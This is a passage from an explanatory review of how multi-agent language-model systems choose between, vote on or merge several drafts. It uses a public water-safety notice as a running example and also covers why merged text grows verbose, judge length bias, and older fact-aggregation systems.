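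| Selection | One draft, unchanged | The text keeps one plan and one voice | Every point that only the other drafts made |
| Merging | A new text based on several drafts | Good points from different drafts can appear together | The new text can drop, distort or contradict what the drafts contained |
| Side-by-side display | All the drafts, with a summary of how they differ | Nothing disappears, and conflicts stay visible | The reader has to do the choosing |

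In a short text, merging keeps no more points than selection, since the notice has room for only four of the twelve unique points either way. Selection offers three possible sets of four, one from each agent, while merging offers 495 because it can take any four of the twelve. The wider choice helps only if the decision-maker chooses well. One of the 495 sets combines bottled water, baby formula, switching off boilers and the time of the next update, which no single draft does.

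### Why voting fails for prose

A program can count votes only when some answers are identical, and notices almost never are. Suppose that in a 200-word notice, 100 of the words were certain, and the most likely word at each of the other 100 positions had a probability of 90%. Even the most likely notice would then appear about once in 38,000 attempts.

If a program counted votes on each point instead of on whole notices, the result would be poor. Any point found in only one draft would lose two votes to one. The three drafts give different answers on drinking water, so none would win a majority. The resulting notice would have five settled points, no advice about drinking the water, and half the page empty.

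Agents can also read the numbered drafts and each vote for one. This works for prose, but it returns a single draft unchanged, so it is selection with several judges.

### Ranking the drafts, then merging the best

*LLM-BLENDER* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), an early system for open-ended requests, combined selection and merging. When 11 open models were run on the same instructions, Vicuna gave the best answer most often, but only 21% of the time. Choosing an answer separately for each instruction could therefore beat always using the same model.

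Their selector is a small trained model that reads the instruction and two answers together and estimates which answer is better. Jiang and colleagues compare answers in pairs because good answers often differ in small ways that are easy to miss when scoring each one alone. If $s_{ij}$ is the selector's confidence that answer $i$ is better than answer $j$, the total for answer $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(s_{ij} - s_{ji}\big)$$

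With 11 answers this takes 110 comparisons, since the selector reads each pair in both orders. A second trained model then receives the instruction and the three highest-ranked answers and writes a new one. ChatGPT ranked the results, with 1 as the best possible rank:

| Method | Average rank |
| --- | --- |
| An answer picked at random | 6.14 |
| Best single model | 3.90 |
| Selector's first choice | 3.20 |
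| New answer merged from the top three | 3.01 |

Selection improved the average rank by 0.70 places, compared with 0.19 for merging. Better selection could have improved it much further, since a selector that always agreed with ChatGPT would have had an average rank of 1. The candidates were therefore good enough, but the selector often missed the best one.

A selector cannot return anything better than its best candidate. Jiang and colleagues added the merging step to get past this limit, and their results on one measure, BERTScore, suggest that it did. BERTScore uses embeddings to measure how close an answer is to a reference answer. Always picking the closest of the 11 answers would have scored 77.67, while the merged answers scored 79.09. On two other automatic measures, the merged answers scored lower than the best possible selection.

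The merging model had an advantage that prompted decision-makers lack, because Jiang and colleagues had trained it to reproduce reference answers and ChatGPT had access to the reference answers when it ranked the results.

### Merging in layers

Mixture-of-Agents needs no training. Wang and colleagues arrange ordinary models in layers and connect them with a prompt. In the first layer, several models answer the task independently. Each model in the next layer receives the task and all of those answers, and writes its own merged version. If $A_{i,j}$ is model $j$ in layer $i$ and $x_1$ is the original task, then

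$$y_i = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n}\big[A_{i,j}(x_i)\big] + x_1, \qquad x_{i+1} = y_i$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means putting the answers into the merging prompt, and $+$ means adding the task to that prompt. So $y_i$ is the input to the next layer, not a finished text. The last layer needs only one model, and its reply is the final answer. The standard version has six models in each of the first two layers and one in the third, for a total of 13 calls.

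For the water notice, the engineer, the resident and the editor would each write a draft. Three models in a second layer would then each merge all three drafts, and a seventh call would merge the results, without any critiques being written. This resembles a round of debate, but a debating agent normally revises its own draft, whereas each second-layer model treats all the drafts equally.

The merging prompt instructs the model to combine the responses into a single high-quality reply that is accurate, comprehensive, coherent and well structured. It includes a warning that some of the information may be biased or incorrect, with instructions to evaluate it critically and not simply copy the answers. The prompt sets no length limit and gives no rule for settling disagreements, such as the one about when the water is safe.

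Wang and colleagues compared merging with selection by having Qwen1.5-110B-Chat do both with the same six answers. Merging had a clearly higher length-controlled win rate. However, the selection prompt allowed Qwen to output only the name of the model that wrote the best answer, so it couldn't reason in writing before choosing, while it could write at length when merging. Comparing the answers in writing before selecting one might have closed some of the gap.

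The merged answers also shared more wording with the drafts that GPT-4 preferred, which suggests that the merging model gave more weight to better drafts. In one example, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". GPT-4 gave WizardLM's draft a preference score of 0.99 out of 1 and Qwen's a score of 0.35. When Qwen merged the six drafts, it kept much of its own text but added the song's 12 weeks at the top of the chart from WizardLM's draft and the background of the two performers from LLaMA-3's. The merged answer also scored 0.99. Qwen combined material from several drafts here, whereas Ann and colleagues saw one proposal copied on most of their optimisation tasks, but selecting WizardLM's draft would have given the same score.

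Layers also make the user wait, because the system can't show the first word of its answer until every earlier layer has finished. This delay matters in a chat but hardly at all for a notice about an event next Tuesday.

### Good writers that merge badly

Wang and colleagues tested each of their six models as the decision-maker, with all six supplying drafts. The table compares the results with the win rates that Li and colleagues measured for the same models writing alone:

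| Model | Writing alone | Merging six drafts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 43.9% | 61.3% | +17.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 36.6% | 59.3% | +22.7 |
| WizardLM-2-8x22B | 53.1% | 52.9% | −0.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 30.2% | 48.4% | +18.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 45.0% | +10.6 |
| dbrx-instruct | 25.4% | 41.5% | +16.1 |

WizardLM was the best writer and, at 63.8%, the best source of drafts for Qwen to merge. As a decision-maker it scored 52.9%, about the same as when it wrote alone. Six drafts were of almost no use to it. (Wang and colleagues' own figure for WizardLM alone was 51.3%, which leaves a gain of less than two points.)

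Part of the explanation may be that WizardLM already had the best draft, so it had less to gain from the others, while the weaker models could improve by borrowing from WizardLM's. But this can't be the full explanation, because both Qwen models used the same six drafts to write answers that beat WizardLM's by a wide margin.

The table also shows that merging can produce worse answers than returning a single model's draft. Always returning WizardLM's draft would have scored 53.1%, at least as well as four of the six models did by merging. Wang and colleagues describe LLaMA-3 as good at both drafting and merging, but its merged answers scored lower than WizardLM's. A designer therefore needs to test how well candidate models merge, and to include returning the best draft as one of the options.

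### Sending suggestions before the merge

In Mixture-of-Agents, a model can use another model's draft but can't tell that model what is wrong with it. Wen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTION-MOA*, added this step. Their main system used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1, and each layer works as follows:

1. All five models answer independently.
2. Each model compares its answer with each of the others and writes suggestions for improving them. It also reviews its own answer.
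3. Each model revises its answer, using only the suggestions it considers reasonable.
4. Claude combines the results into one answer.

If each model writes suggestions for one peer at a time, a layer takes 36 calls: five answers, 20 sets of suggestions, five self-reviews, five revisions and one merge. The system can run up to five layers. From the second layer on, one more call merges the new answer with those from all earlier layers, so a good point lost in one layer can be restored.

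The prompt for suggestions has the reviewer look for parts of its own answer that could improve the other one, which encourages additions more than corrections. The resident would readily tell the editor to mention bottled water, but might not object to the words "safe at 6 p.m."

Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose, at a considerable price:

| Method | Tokens per question | Win rate |
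| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture-of-Agents, one layer | 44,000 | 84.6% |
| Mixture-of-Agents, three layers | 287,000 | 88.6% |
| With suggestions, one layer | 285,000 | 89.5% |
| With suggestions, five layers | 1,189,000 | 91.2% |

Suggestions raised the win rate by about one point when the numbers of tokens were nearly equal. Reusing stored computation for repeated text would reduce the third row's count to 204,000 tokens, and the fourth row's count already includes this reduction. From the top row to the bottom, the number of tokens rises 27-fold and the win rate rises by about six and a half points. Most of the improvement came from the first merge, since the best of the five models scored only 73.5% alone.

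To check whether the suggestions corrected mistakes, Wen and colleagues also had Claude compare Qwen-Max's first and revised answers to 805 questions. Claude found that revision had corrected an error in 46 answers (5.7%) and otherwise improved another 107 (13.3%). These percentages are of all the answers, including those without errors, so they don't show what proportion of errors the suggestions corrected. Wen and colleagues don't report how many answers got worse.

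In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the choice of decision-maker mattered more than the suggestions. With five models contributing, the win rate was 91.2% when Claude did the merging and 78.3% when Gemini did. Wen and colleagues present Gemini as a strong writer that merges badly, but this depends on the measure. Its ordinary win rate of 83.0% was the second highest of the five, while its length-controlled win rate of 65.7% was the second lowest. Claude had the best length-controlled score both as a writer and as a merger. WizardLM shows a clearer difference between writing and merging ability than Gemini does.

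### Merging summaries that agents refined separately

Agents can also improve their drafts without seeing each other's work before the merge. *Compact Language Models with Iterative Text Refinement for Health Dialogue Summarization* (Cheng, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to summarise conversations between people and health assistants. It used models small enough to run on a laptop, because privacy rules can prevent a company from sending health data elsewhere. Two to four copies of one model each summarise the conversation, then check their own summary for repetition and missing information and revise it. A final call to the same model writes a new summary using all of these summaries as reference material.

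Cheng and colleagues chose this design because two good summaries of one conversation can emphasise different things, and agents that read one another's summaries may all settle on the same version. They compared it with a single summary and with a debate that ended in a merge. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every pair in both orders. The first number in each cell is for 161 wellness conversations and the second is for 200 medical dialogues.

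| Model | Single summary | Refined separately, then merged | Debated, then merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B (4 agents, 1 round) | 19.9% / 16.5% | 32.9% / 42.0% | 11.8% / 32.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini (4 agents, 3 rounds) | 36.0% / 22.5% | 29.8% / 33.0% | 4.3% / 2.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (3 agents, 3 rounds) | 48.4% / 43.0% | 52.8% / 38.5% | 61.5% / 31.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (4 agents, 2 rounds) | 8.1% / 4.5% | 2.5% / 0.0% | 5.0% / 2.0% |

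Gemma-2-2B gained the most. Merging four independent first drafts, without any refinement, raised its win rate on the medical dialogues from 16.5% to 42.0%. Cheng and colleagues had picked the number of agents and rounds that worked best for each model on a separate set of conversations. For Gemma-2-2B, this was four agents and a single round, in which the agents only write summaries.

The comparison with debate is harder to interpret. If a one-round debate also ends before the agents have read anything, the two methods are the same for Gemma, so something else, perhaps the wording of the prompts, must explain part of the large gap between their results. Among the models that ran several rounds, keeping the agents apart clearly helped Phi-3, which did far worse after debate. It didn't always help Llama-3.2-3B, which did better after debate on the wellness conversations and worse on the medical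 ones.

The smallest Llama model did best with a single summary. Cheng and colleagues found that it sometimes continued the conversation with the patient instead of summarising it. Extra calls to such a model mostly add more chances for it to get the task wrong.

Four medical experts also compared 30 of Phi-3's merged summaries with Gemini's. On average, they preferred the merged summary 48% of the time and Gemini's 33%. They did not see Phi-3's single summaries, so the comparison supports the finished system but doesn't measure how much merging contributed.

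### Voting compared with consensus

Most studies that compare ways of deciding also change other parts of the debate. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, kept the rest of the setup fixed and compared seven decision rules. Three agents with expert personas, all running Llama 3 8B, discussed questions with known answers. Under consensus rules, they worked on one shared solution until a majority, more than two thirds, or all of them agreed. Under voting rules, they kept several solutions and voted after the third turn in one of four ways:

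- **Simple:** each agent votes for one solution.
- **Ranked:** each agent puts the solutions in order.
- **Cumulative:** each agent divides up to 25 points among the solutions.
- **Approval:** each agent votes for as many solutions as it likes.

On average, consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on three sets of knowledge questions but 13.2 points lower on three sets of reasoning questions. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes several agents check the same facts, while voting preserves different lines of reasoning.

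Voting's advantage comes almost entirely from two of the three reasoning datasets, where it led by 26.4 and 13.1 points. On the third, it led by 0.2. The largest gap, on murder mysteries, arose partly because the small model failed to follow its instructions under the consensus rules. This gap did not appear when Kaesberg and colleagues used the 70B version of Llama 3. Agents also talked longer under voting, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4 under consensus.

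Approval voting ended without a decision in 59% of cases, because agents tended to approve everything, which produced ties. Three agents asked whether each water notice is acceptable would probably approve them all. Giving each agent only one vote, or a fixed number of points, forces a choice.

The other result is that accuracy improved when agents worked more independently before the decision. In the standard procedure, one agent proposed a solution and the rest mostly polished it. On StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average when every agent first wrote its own solution. It rose by 7.4 points when the agents also stopped discussing and saw only one another's solutions from the previous turn. Telling agents to be critical made their final answers just as varied as limiting discussion did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so variety alone doesn't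 explain the benefit. The critical prompt may only have made agents disagree, without giving them the different solutions, backed by reasons, that independent work produced.

Agents checking the final answer challenged it less often after reading the discussion that led to it, with 60% fewer challenges on StrategyQA. Challenges rarely improved an answer in these tests, but a reader who hasn't seen the discussion seems more willing to question a notice than one who has just read three agents agreeing about it.

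### What merging can add to a single prompt

In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) worked out mathematically when merging drafts from the same model can produce something that a better prompt could not. They describe a text by how much it contains of each kind of content. The designer can't set these amounts directly, because a prompt can only reward broader qualities. The model writes whatever mixture scores best on those qualities within a fixed budget.

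Suppose the water company wants a notice that is half engineering detail and half practical help, but its prompt can ask only for text that is "informative" and "caring". A page of engineering detail scores 1 for informative, and a page of practical help scores 1 for caring. A page of general reassurance is a little of both and scores 0.6 on each:

| What fills the page | Informative | Caring |
| --- | --- | --- |
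| Engineering detail | 1 | 0 |
| Practical help | 0 | 1 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General reassurance | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The company wants a notice that is half engineering detail and half practical help. A single model prompted to be both informative and caring will write general reassurance instead, however the prompt weighs the two qualities, because reassurance beats the half-and-half notice on both. But an agent prompted only to be informative will write engineering detail, and another prompted only to be caring will write practical help. The decision-maker can then combine half of each draft into the notice.

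Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call this support expansion, meaning that the merged text covers kinds of content that no one prompt brings out together. They prove that merging must use at least one of three mechanisms to reach a text that a single prompt can't. The other two can work by removing content:

- **Feasibility expansion:** the merged text has a mixture that the model can't produce under any prompt. Suppose a model can't give safety advice without adding either an apology or a slogan. If one draft has the advice and an apology and another has the advice and a slogan, keeping only what they share leaves the advice alone.
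- **Binding set contraction:** the model could write the advice alone, but the available prompts all push it to include as much other material as its limits allow. Keeping only the shared content again removes the excess.

Feasibility expansion always gives the designer something new. The other mechanisms do so only under further conditions.

The theory distinguishes two ways of merging drafts. Keeping only what the drafts share can remove unwanted material, but it can't broaden coverage, and it doesn't help if the model can already produce any kind of content separately. Combining everything in the drafts can help even a perfectly capable model if the prompts are imprecise. Merging should therefore remain useful as models improve, mainly for combining different material.

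A test with GPT-4o-mini also shows the limits of this argument. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan wanted a list of paper titles covering complexity theory and macroeconomics, but their prompts could mention only "computer science theory" and "economics". Joining two lists gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest list from any single prompt had 74% and 0%. They no longer needed to merge when they could name both narrow topics in one prompt, which gave 52% and 51% (a title could count towards both).

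Better prompt wording did not always remove the need to combine lists. In another test, the goal was to get papers on blockchain with as little as possible on distributed systems, and the prompts could name both topics. When only the titles shared by two lists were kept, 67% were on blockchain and 22% on distributed systems. The closest single prompt gave the same share on blockchain but 39% on distributed systems.

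The theory assumes that a program adds or intersects the drafts exactly, but a language model that merges three notices can misread one or invent a link between two sentences. And a text that no single prompt could produce isn't necessarily better. For the water notice, this suggests using several agents mainly to find points the company hasn't thought to put in the prompt.

### What the user gets to see

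Three available systems handle the final step differently. One is Karpathy's llm-council, the program with a "chairman" that Krishnan tested. According to VentureBeat, the models rank one another's answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the chairman receives both the original answers and the rankings. No model revises its answer after the review, so the rankings only show the chairman which answers the other models thought best. According to Karpathy's description, users can open each original answer in a tab, which lets them recover an idea that the chairman left out.

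The rankings reflect the models' preferences, which may differ from the user's. When Karpathy read a book with the council, the models consistently rated GPT-5.1 most insightful, but he found it "too wordy" and preferred Gemini's more condensed answers. This is only one reader's impression, though it fits LLM judges' known preference for longer texts. A chairman that relies on such rankings may start from a wordier draft than the user would choose.

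xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sells a similar arrangement as a service. According to xAI's *Multi Agent* page, either four or 16 agents discuss a request, and a leader agent combines their findings into the final answer. Users pay for the tokens of every agent, but by default they receive only the leader's answer and the record of the tools it used. The other agents' work is encrypted, and developers can request it in that form to continue a conversation. This gives the user one clean text to read. It also means that if one of 16 agents had found the laboratory schedule and the leader had left it out, the user would have no way of knowing.

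Microsoft's Model Council, an early-access feature of the Researcher tool in Copilot, sends the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model. Instead of merging the two reports, it keeps both whole and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what appears in only one. The user can then choose one report or combine the two.

This display would help an employee of the water company more than a polished merged notice, because it would put "6 p.m. on Tuesday" next to "after a laboratory clears a sample" before anyone published either. The summary could still miss the conflict, and the employee would have to read much more text. The residents can't use the display because they need one notice, so the employee still has to pick a draft or merge them, but can telephone the laboratory first.

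## Verbosity and redundancy in merged text

If the employee asks a model to merge the three water notices, the result will probably be too long. The drafts contain 18 distinct points of about 20 words each, so a model that keeps them all and repeats nothing will write about 360 words for a page that holds 200. It may also include the same point twice if the drafts word it differently. If that happens with three of the shared points, the notice grows to about 420 words.

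| Merged notice | Points written | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ten points that readers need | 10 | 200 |
| Every distinct point once | 18 | 360 |
| The same, with three shared points written twice | 21 | 420 |
| All three drafts pasted together | 30 | 600 |

Suppose residents need only ten points from a notice, which take 200 words, but the merged draft makes 18 points in 360 words and uses another 60 to repeat some of them. The eight extra points are verbosity, and the repeats are redundancy. Removing every duplicate would cut only 60 of the 220 surplus words. The other 160 contain accurate information that appears once, such as how to claim for losses, and to cut them someone has to decide that residents can do without it. On a web page with room for 18 points, the same 360 words might not be too many. Some repetition is also deliberate, as when a notice puts "do not drink the water"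 at both the top and the bottom.

Adding agents makes the verbosity worse. If $N$ drafts share $s$ points and each adds $u$ points of its own, a merge that keeps every point contains $s + Nu$ points. With six shared points and four more from each draft, five agents would produce 26 points, or 520 words at 20 words per point. In practice the growth slows, because later agents repeat points that earlier ones have made.

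### Prompts that ask for a comprehensive answer

The simplest cause of extra length in merged text is that designers ask for it. The Mixture-of-Agents prompt from Wang and colleagues, for example, tells the model to write a comprehensive reply and sets no length limit. This gives the model a reason to keep points from the responses it merges and no reason to cut them.

Wang and colleagues tested their system on FLASK, a benchmark that scores answers separately on 12 skills. The merged answers did better than those Qwen1.5-110B-Chat wrote alone on completeness, correctness, insightfulness and several other skills. They did less well on conciseness, and Wang and colleagues describe them as marginally more verbose. These results fit the prompt's instructions, which include the word "comprehensive", but Wang and colleagues did not test a version without that word, so the prompt is a likely but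 unproven cause of the extra length.

### Critics that mostly ask for additions

Models also tend to suggest additions when they review a text. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) collected 5,750 suggestions for improving 22 documents from each of three models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Expert editors made suggestions for five of the documents. The models' most common verbs included "add", "include" and "explain", while the editors often used "remove", "replace" and "rewrite". For a guide to planning food for a backpacking trip, GPT-4o suggested adding advice on vitamins and portion control, Gemini suggested a new section on the joys and challenges of cooking outdoors, and an editor suggested condensing two paragraphs.

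The comparison may exaggerate the difference because the researchers filtered the model's suggestions for variety but not the editors'. They discarded any model suggestion that was too similar to an earlier one for the same document. This probably favoured additions, since a model can keep suggesting new topics to add, but there are only so many distinct ways to tell a writer to cut.

In a second experiment, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o each carried out their own suggestions in ten batches of five. After each batch, people compared the new version with the original and rated the change on a five-point scale. Ratings tended to be lower when a model inserted more text and higher when it deleted more. Claude carried out its suggestions more accurately than the other two but inserted far more text. Its documents scored about 0.6 points lower than Gemini's and 0.2 points lower than GPT-4o's.

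These are correlations, and the readers may have disliked the extra words less than the change of subject that came with them. The suggestions in each batch were as different as possible from the edits already made, and heavy insertion pulled the documents away from their original subject. Either way, doing exactly what the critic asked did not make up for adding too much. The models are from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different now.

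Assigning roles in a debate probably makes agents more likely to add text. The engineer will notice that a draft leaves out boilers, and the resident will notice that it leaves out baby formula, but neither is told to point out that the draft has no room for more. Few systems give any agent that job. Editors are rare, as Motger and colleagues found, and even an editor may not be told to shorten the text.

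### Judges that reward length

A designer may not see the extra length as a problem, because LLM judges tend to reward it. Dubois and colleagues gave other models the same instructions to be concise or detailed that they had given GPT-4 Turbo, and the judge again preferred the detailed answers. The table shows how often four of these models beat GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers with each instruction.

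| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |

A one-sentence difference in the prompt changed Claude 2.1's win rate from 9% to 24%. A team that tunes its merging prompt on ordinary win rates will therefore drift towards longer text, even if it doesn't intend to.

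The correction for length rests on the regression outlined earlier. Let $m$ be the model under test, $b$ the reference model, and $\Delta$ the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference answer. The full regression is

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\big(\Delta / \text{std}(\Delta)\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

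Here $\theta$ is a model's general quality, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi$ is how strongly that difficulty affects a model. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much the judge's verdict on this model depends on length. The tanh makes the effect of length level off. It equals 0.76 when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, 0.96 at two and nearly 1 at three.

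Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference on every instruction, so the first and last terms are zero, and $\phi$ is 0.8. If its answers are all one standard deviation longer than the reference's, the regression predicts a win rate of logistic(0.61), or about 65%. At two standard deviations it predicts 68%. Setting the length term to zero gives 50%, which is correct for two equally good models.

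The correction can also overrate short answers. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The resulting answers won 3.7% of the time, but a plain regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

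More importantly for merged text, length control removes the reward for extra words without penalizing them. A 420-word notice and a 200-word notice could have the same length-controlled win rate, although the longer one is useless to the water company because it doesn't fit on the page. Reporting the word count next to the win rate would show the problem.

People can prefer longer text too. The benchmark originally did not control for length because the human judges in its data showed a similar bias. This seems to conflict with the finding that readers disliked heavy insertions. One possible explanation is that readers see extra detail as a sign of effort when they compare two new answers, but notice the added length when they already know the document.

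Human readers and model judges can also disagree about length. Karpathy found GPT-5.1 too wordy, although his council of models ranked it highest. VentureBeat reports that the models often ranked another model's answer above their own, so a preference for their own writing doesn't fully explain the result. A preference for longer answers might explain it, but the models could also have ranked GPT-5.1 highly for some other quality that Karpathy didn't value.

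### Which model makes the merged answer long

The difference between the two win rates also gives a rough idea of where the length comes from. When a system's ordinary win rate is higher than its length-controlled one, the judge was probably rewarding it for answers longer than the reference. When it is lower, the answers were probably shorter and the judge was marking them down. Wang and colleagues report both figures for three models, writing alone and as the final decision-maker in Mixture-of-Agents:

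| Model | Alone: ordinary / length-controlled | Gap | Merging: ordinary / length-controlled | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 51.3% / 57.5% | −6.2 | 78.7% / 65.7% | +13.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 33.8% / 43.9% | −10.1 | 59.8% / 65.1% | −5.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 26.5% / 36.6% | −10.1 | 57.0% / 59.3% | −2.3 |

GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model received material from the same six models, so the opposite gaps must come from the last step. Probably GPT-4o's merged answers were longer than the reference and Qwen's were shorter. GPT-4o was not especially wordy when it wrote alone, but it seems to have become so when combining the six texts.

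The drafts probably contributed to the verbosity as well. WizardLM, one of the six models that supplied them, had an ordinary win rate of 62.3% and a length-controlled rate of 51.3%, which suggests that its answers were long. All three decision-makers in the table moved towards longer answers when they merged drafts, including the smaller Qwen model, which used one fewer layer. The larger Qwen model's shift was modest, which fits its "marginally more verbose" answers on FLASK. Most likely, wordy drafts lead every decision-maker to write longer answers, and some decision-makers condense what they read while others keep most of it.

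The gap is only an indirect measure, since Dubois and colleagues' method fits a separate length coefficient for each system, but it matters for the choice of decision-maker. GPT-4o leads Qwen by 18.9 points in ordinary win rate and by 0.6 points after the correction, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Someone who needs a short notice would lose little by choosing Qwen. In Karpathy's program, the default chairman is Gemini 3, from the same family as the model whose condensed answers he preferred.

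### Combining facts before choosing words

Long before language models could write documents, researchers built programs that shortened text by merging facts before turning them into sentences. They called this aggregation.

Shaw, in *Conciseness through Aggregation in Text Generation*, described how this worked in PLANDoc, a program from the mid-1990s that wrote reports on telephone engineers' decisions. Each record in its input gave a type of equipment, a site and a date. Here are four of them:

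| Equipment | Site | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALL-DLC | 3134 | Third quarter |
| DLC | 3130 | First quarter |
| DSS-DLC | 3208 | Third quarter |
| DLC | 3122 | First quarter |

Written out separately, these records take four sentences and 40 words. PLANDoc shortened them in four steps:

1. **Sort.** For each column, the program subtracts the number of different values from the number of records. Dates score 4 − 2 = 2, equipment 4 − 3 = 1 and sites 4 − 4 = 0. It then sorts by the lowest-scoring column first and the highest-scoring last, which puts records with the same date next to each other.
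2. **Merge.** It joins neighbouring records that differ in only one column. The two DLC records become one record with two sites.
3. **Delete.** When two records share a sentence, it leaves out the repeated subject and verb.
4. **Break.** It starts a new sentence when the next record would make the current one confusing.

The result is two sentences and 33 words, and it keeps every fact. The second step also prevents a false statement. The two third-quarter records differ in both equipment and site, so a sentence about "ALL-DLC and DSS-DLC at sites 3134 and 3208" would suggest that both types went to both sites. A language model could make the same mistake with the water notice. Suppose residents can collect bottled water at the school and water for baby formula at the clinic. "Bottled water and formula water are available at the school and the clinic" is shorter, but it would send some parents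 to the wrong place.

Three years later, Harvey and Carberry applied the same idea to merging critiques in *Integrating Text Plans for Conciseness and Coherence*. They started with a program that criticised doctors' plans for treating injured patients, and examined 5,361 of its critiques, issued in 753 sets. Each critique was short and clear by itself, but critiques within a set repeated and sometimes contradicted each other. A writer who receives comments from several agents faces a very similar problem.

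Their system, RTPI, represents each critique as a tree of goals and reasons and merges the trees before writing any text. It resolves conflicts first because Harvey and Carberry expected these to confuse readers most. It then connects related goals, and finally combines repeated ones. In one example, the doctor receives three critiques that call for checking medication allergies, one before an abdominal operation, one before treating a possible gut injury, and one before giving antibiotics. The merged message gives the instruction once with all three reasons, which shortens the text from 39 words to 32.

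On 48 sets of critiques, RTPI reduced the number of separate messages by 18% on average and the number of references to treatments and goals by 12%. The reduction depended on how much the critiques overlapped, ranging from none in some sets to 60% in the most repetitive ones. Three people compared the original and merged versions of 12 sets without knowing which was which. Two preferred the merged version in 11 cases, and the third preferred it in all 12.

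That small test measured whether the messages were easier to understand, not whether they kept everything important. In the allergy example, the merged message left out an important detail. The original critique told the doctor to operate "immediately", but the merged message only says to operate after the allergy check. A small change in wording can matter as much in a notice, for instance if "do not drink the water" becomes "avoid drinking the water".

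A designer can have language models work in the same order by asking for a list before prose. The decision-maker first breaks the three notices into 30 numbered points and groups those that mean the same thing. It then flags the three conflicting answers about drinking water, picks ten points, and writes the notice. An employee can check a list of 18 points much faster than three versions of a finished text.

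But PLANDoc and RTPI had an easier task because their input was coded data, in which two mentions of an allergy check carried the same code. A language model that merges prose has to recognise the same point in different words. Krishnan's study of lost ideas suggests that this matching can go wrong, and an error either leaves a repetition in the text or removes a distinct point.

### Removing duplicates before the merge

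A program can also remove duplicates before any model reads the drafts. *MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for messages between agents. The method computes an embedding of each message and looks for pairs with high similarity. A small language model then merges each pair into one message, which replaces the later one. To limit information loss, the model writes several versions and the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the two originals.

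With 20 agents, this step reduced the input that the agents read from 1.369 million tokens to 1.249 million, or about 9%. Compared with an ordinary system, the reduction was about 7%, because the rest of the method shows agents more messages than usual. Guan and colleagues tested it mainly on questions with fixed answers, and the saving is in what agents read, so the result does not show that the final text would be shorter or better.

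The greater danger is removing something that only looks like a duplicate. Embeddings can miss small but important differences, so two sentences that give different times for when the water is safe may look like repeats. A program that merges them could drop one of the times without anyone realizing, and this is the most important disagreement in the notice. Similarity is a reasonable way to find possible duplicates, but it would be safer to treat two points as the same only if their times, numbers, places and negations also match. Working with separate points also makes more sense than working with whole drafts, since the three notices share six topics but also have twelve points that should be kept.

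### Word limits

The most direct remedy is to give the decision-maker a length limit, which has to apply to the merged text. In the water example, all three agents kept to 200 words, but the merged notice still came to 360.

When a model writes from memory, a shorter limit can also make the text more accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, with target lengths from 100 to 500 words, and checked each factual statement against Wikipedia and then Google Search. The sources supported 94.5% of the statements at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

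The drop in the percentage of supported claims is small, but a longer text also makes more claims. If a 500-word biography makes five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it makes nearly nine times as many unsupported claims.

Early errors had little effect on the accuracy of later text. When the researchers changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue, the accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a point and the rest of the text was no worse. Accuracy declined mainly because the model used its most reliable facts first and then had to use less reliable ones.

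Merging could run into the same limit. Agents running on one model draw on the same facts, so if each must contribute something different, they may include doubtful ones. The water notice avoids this problem if its facts come from the prompt, but an agent could still invent a collection point to meet its quota of ten.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, studied a system that improves prompts by rewriting them and sometimes merging two versions. One merging method keeps both versions' instructions wherever they conflict, which made the prompts about 60% longer with each merge. At that rate, three merges in a row would quadruple the length. In one run with a small model, the added length coincided with a drop of more than 20 points on an instruction-following test, which the researchers attributed to the bloated prompt.

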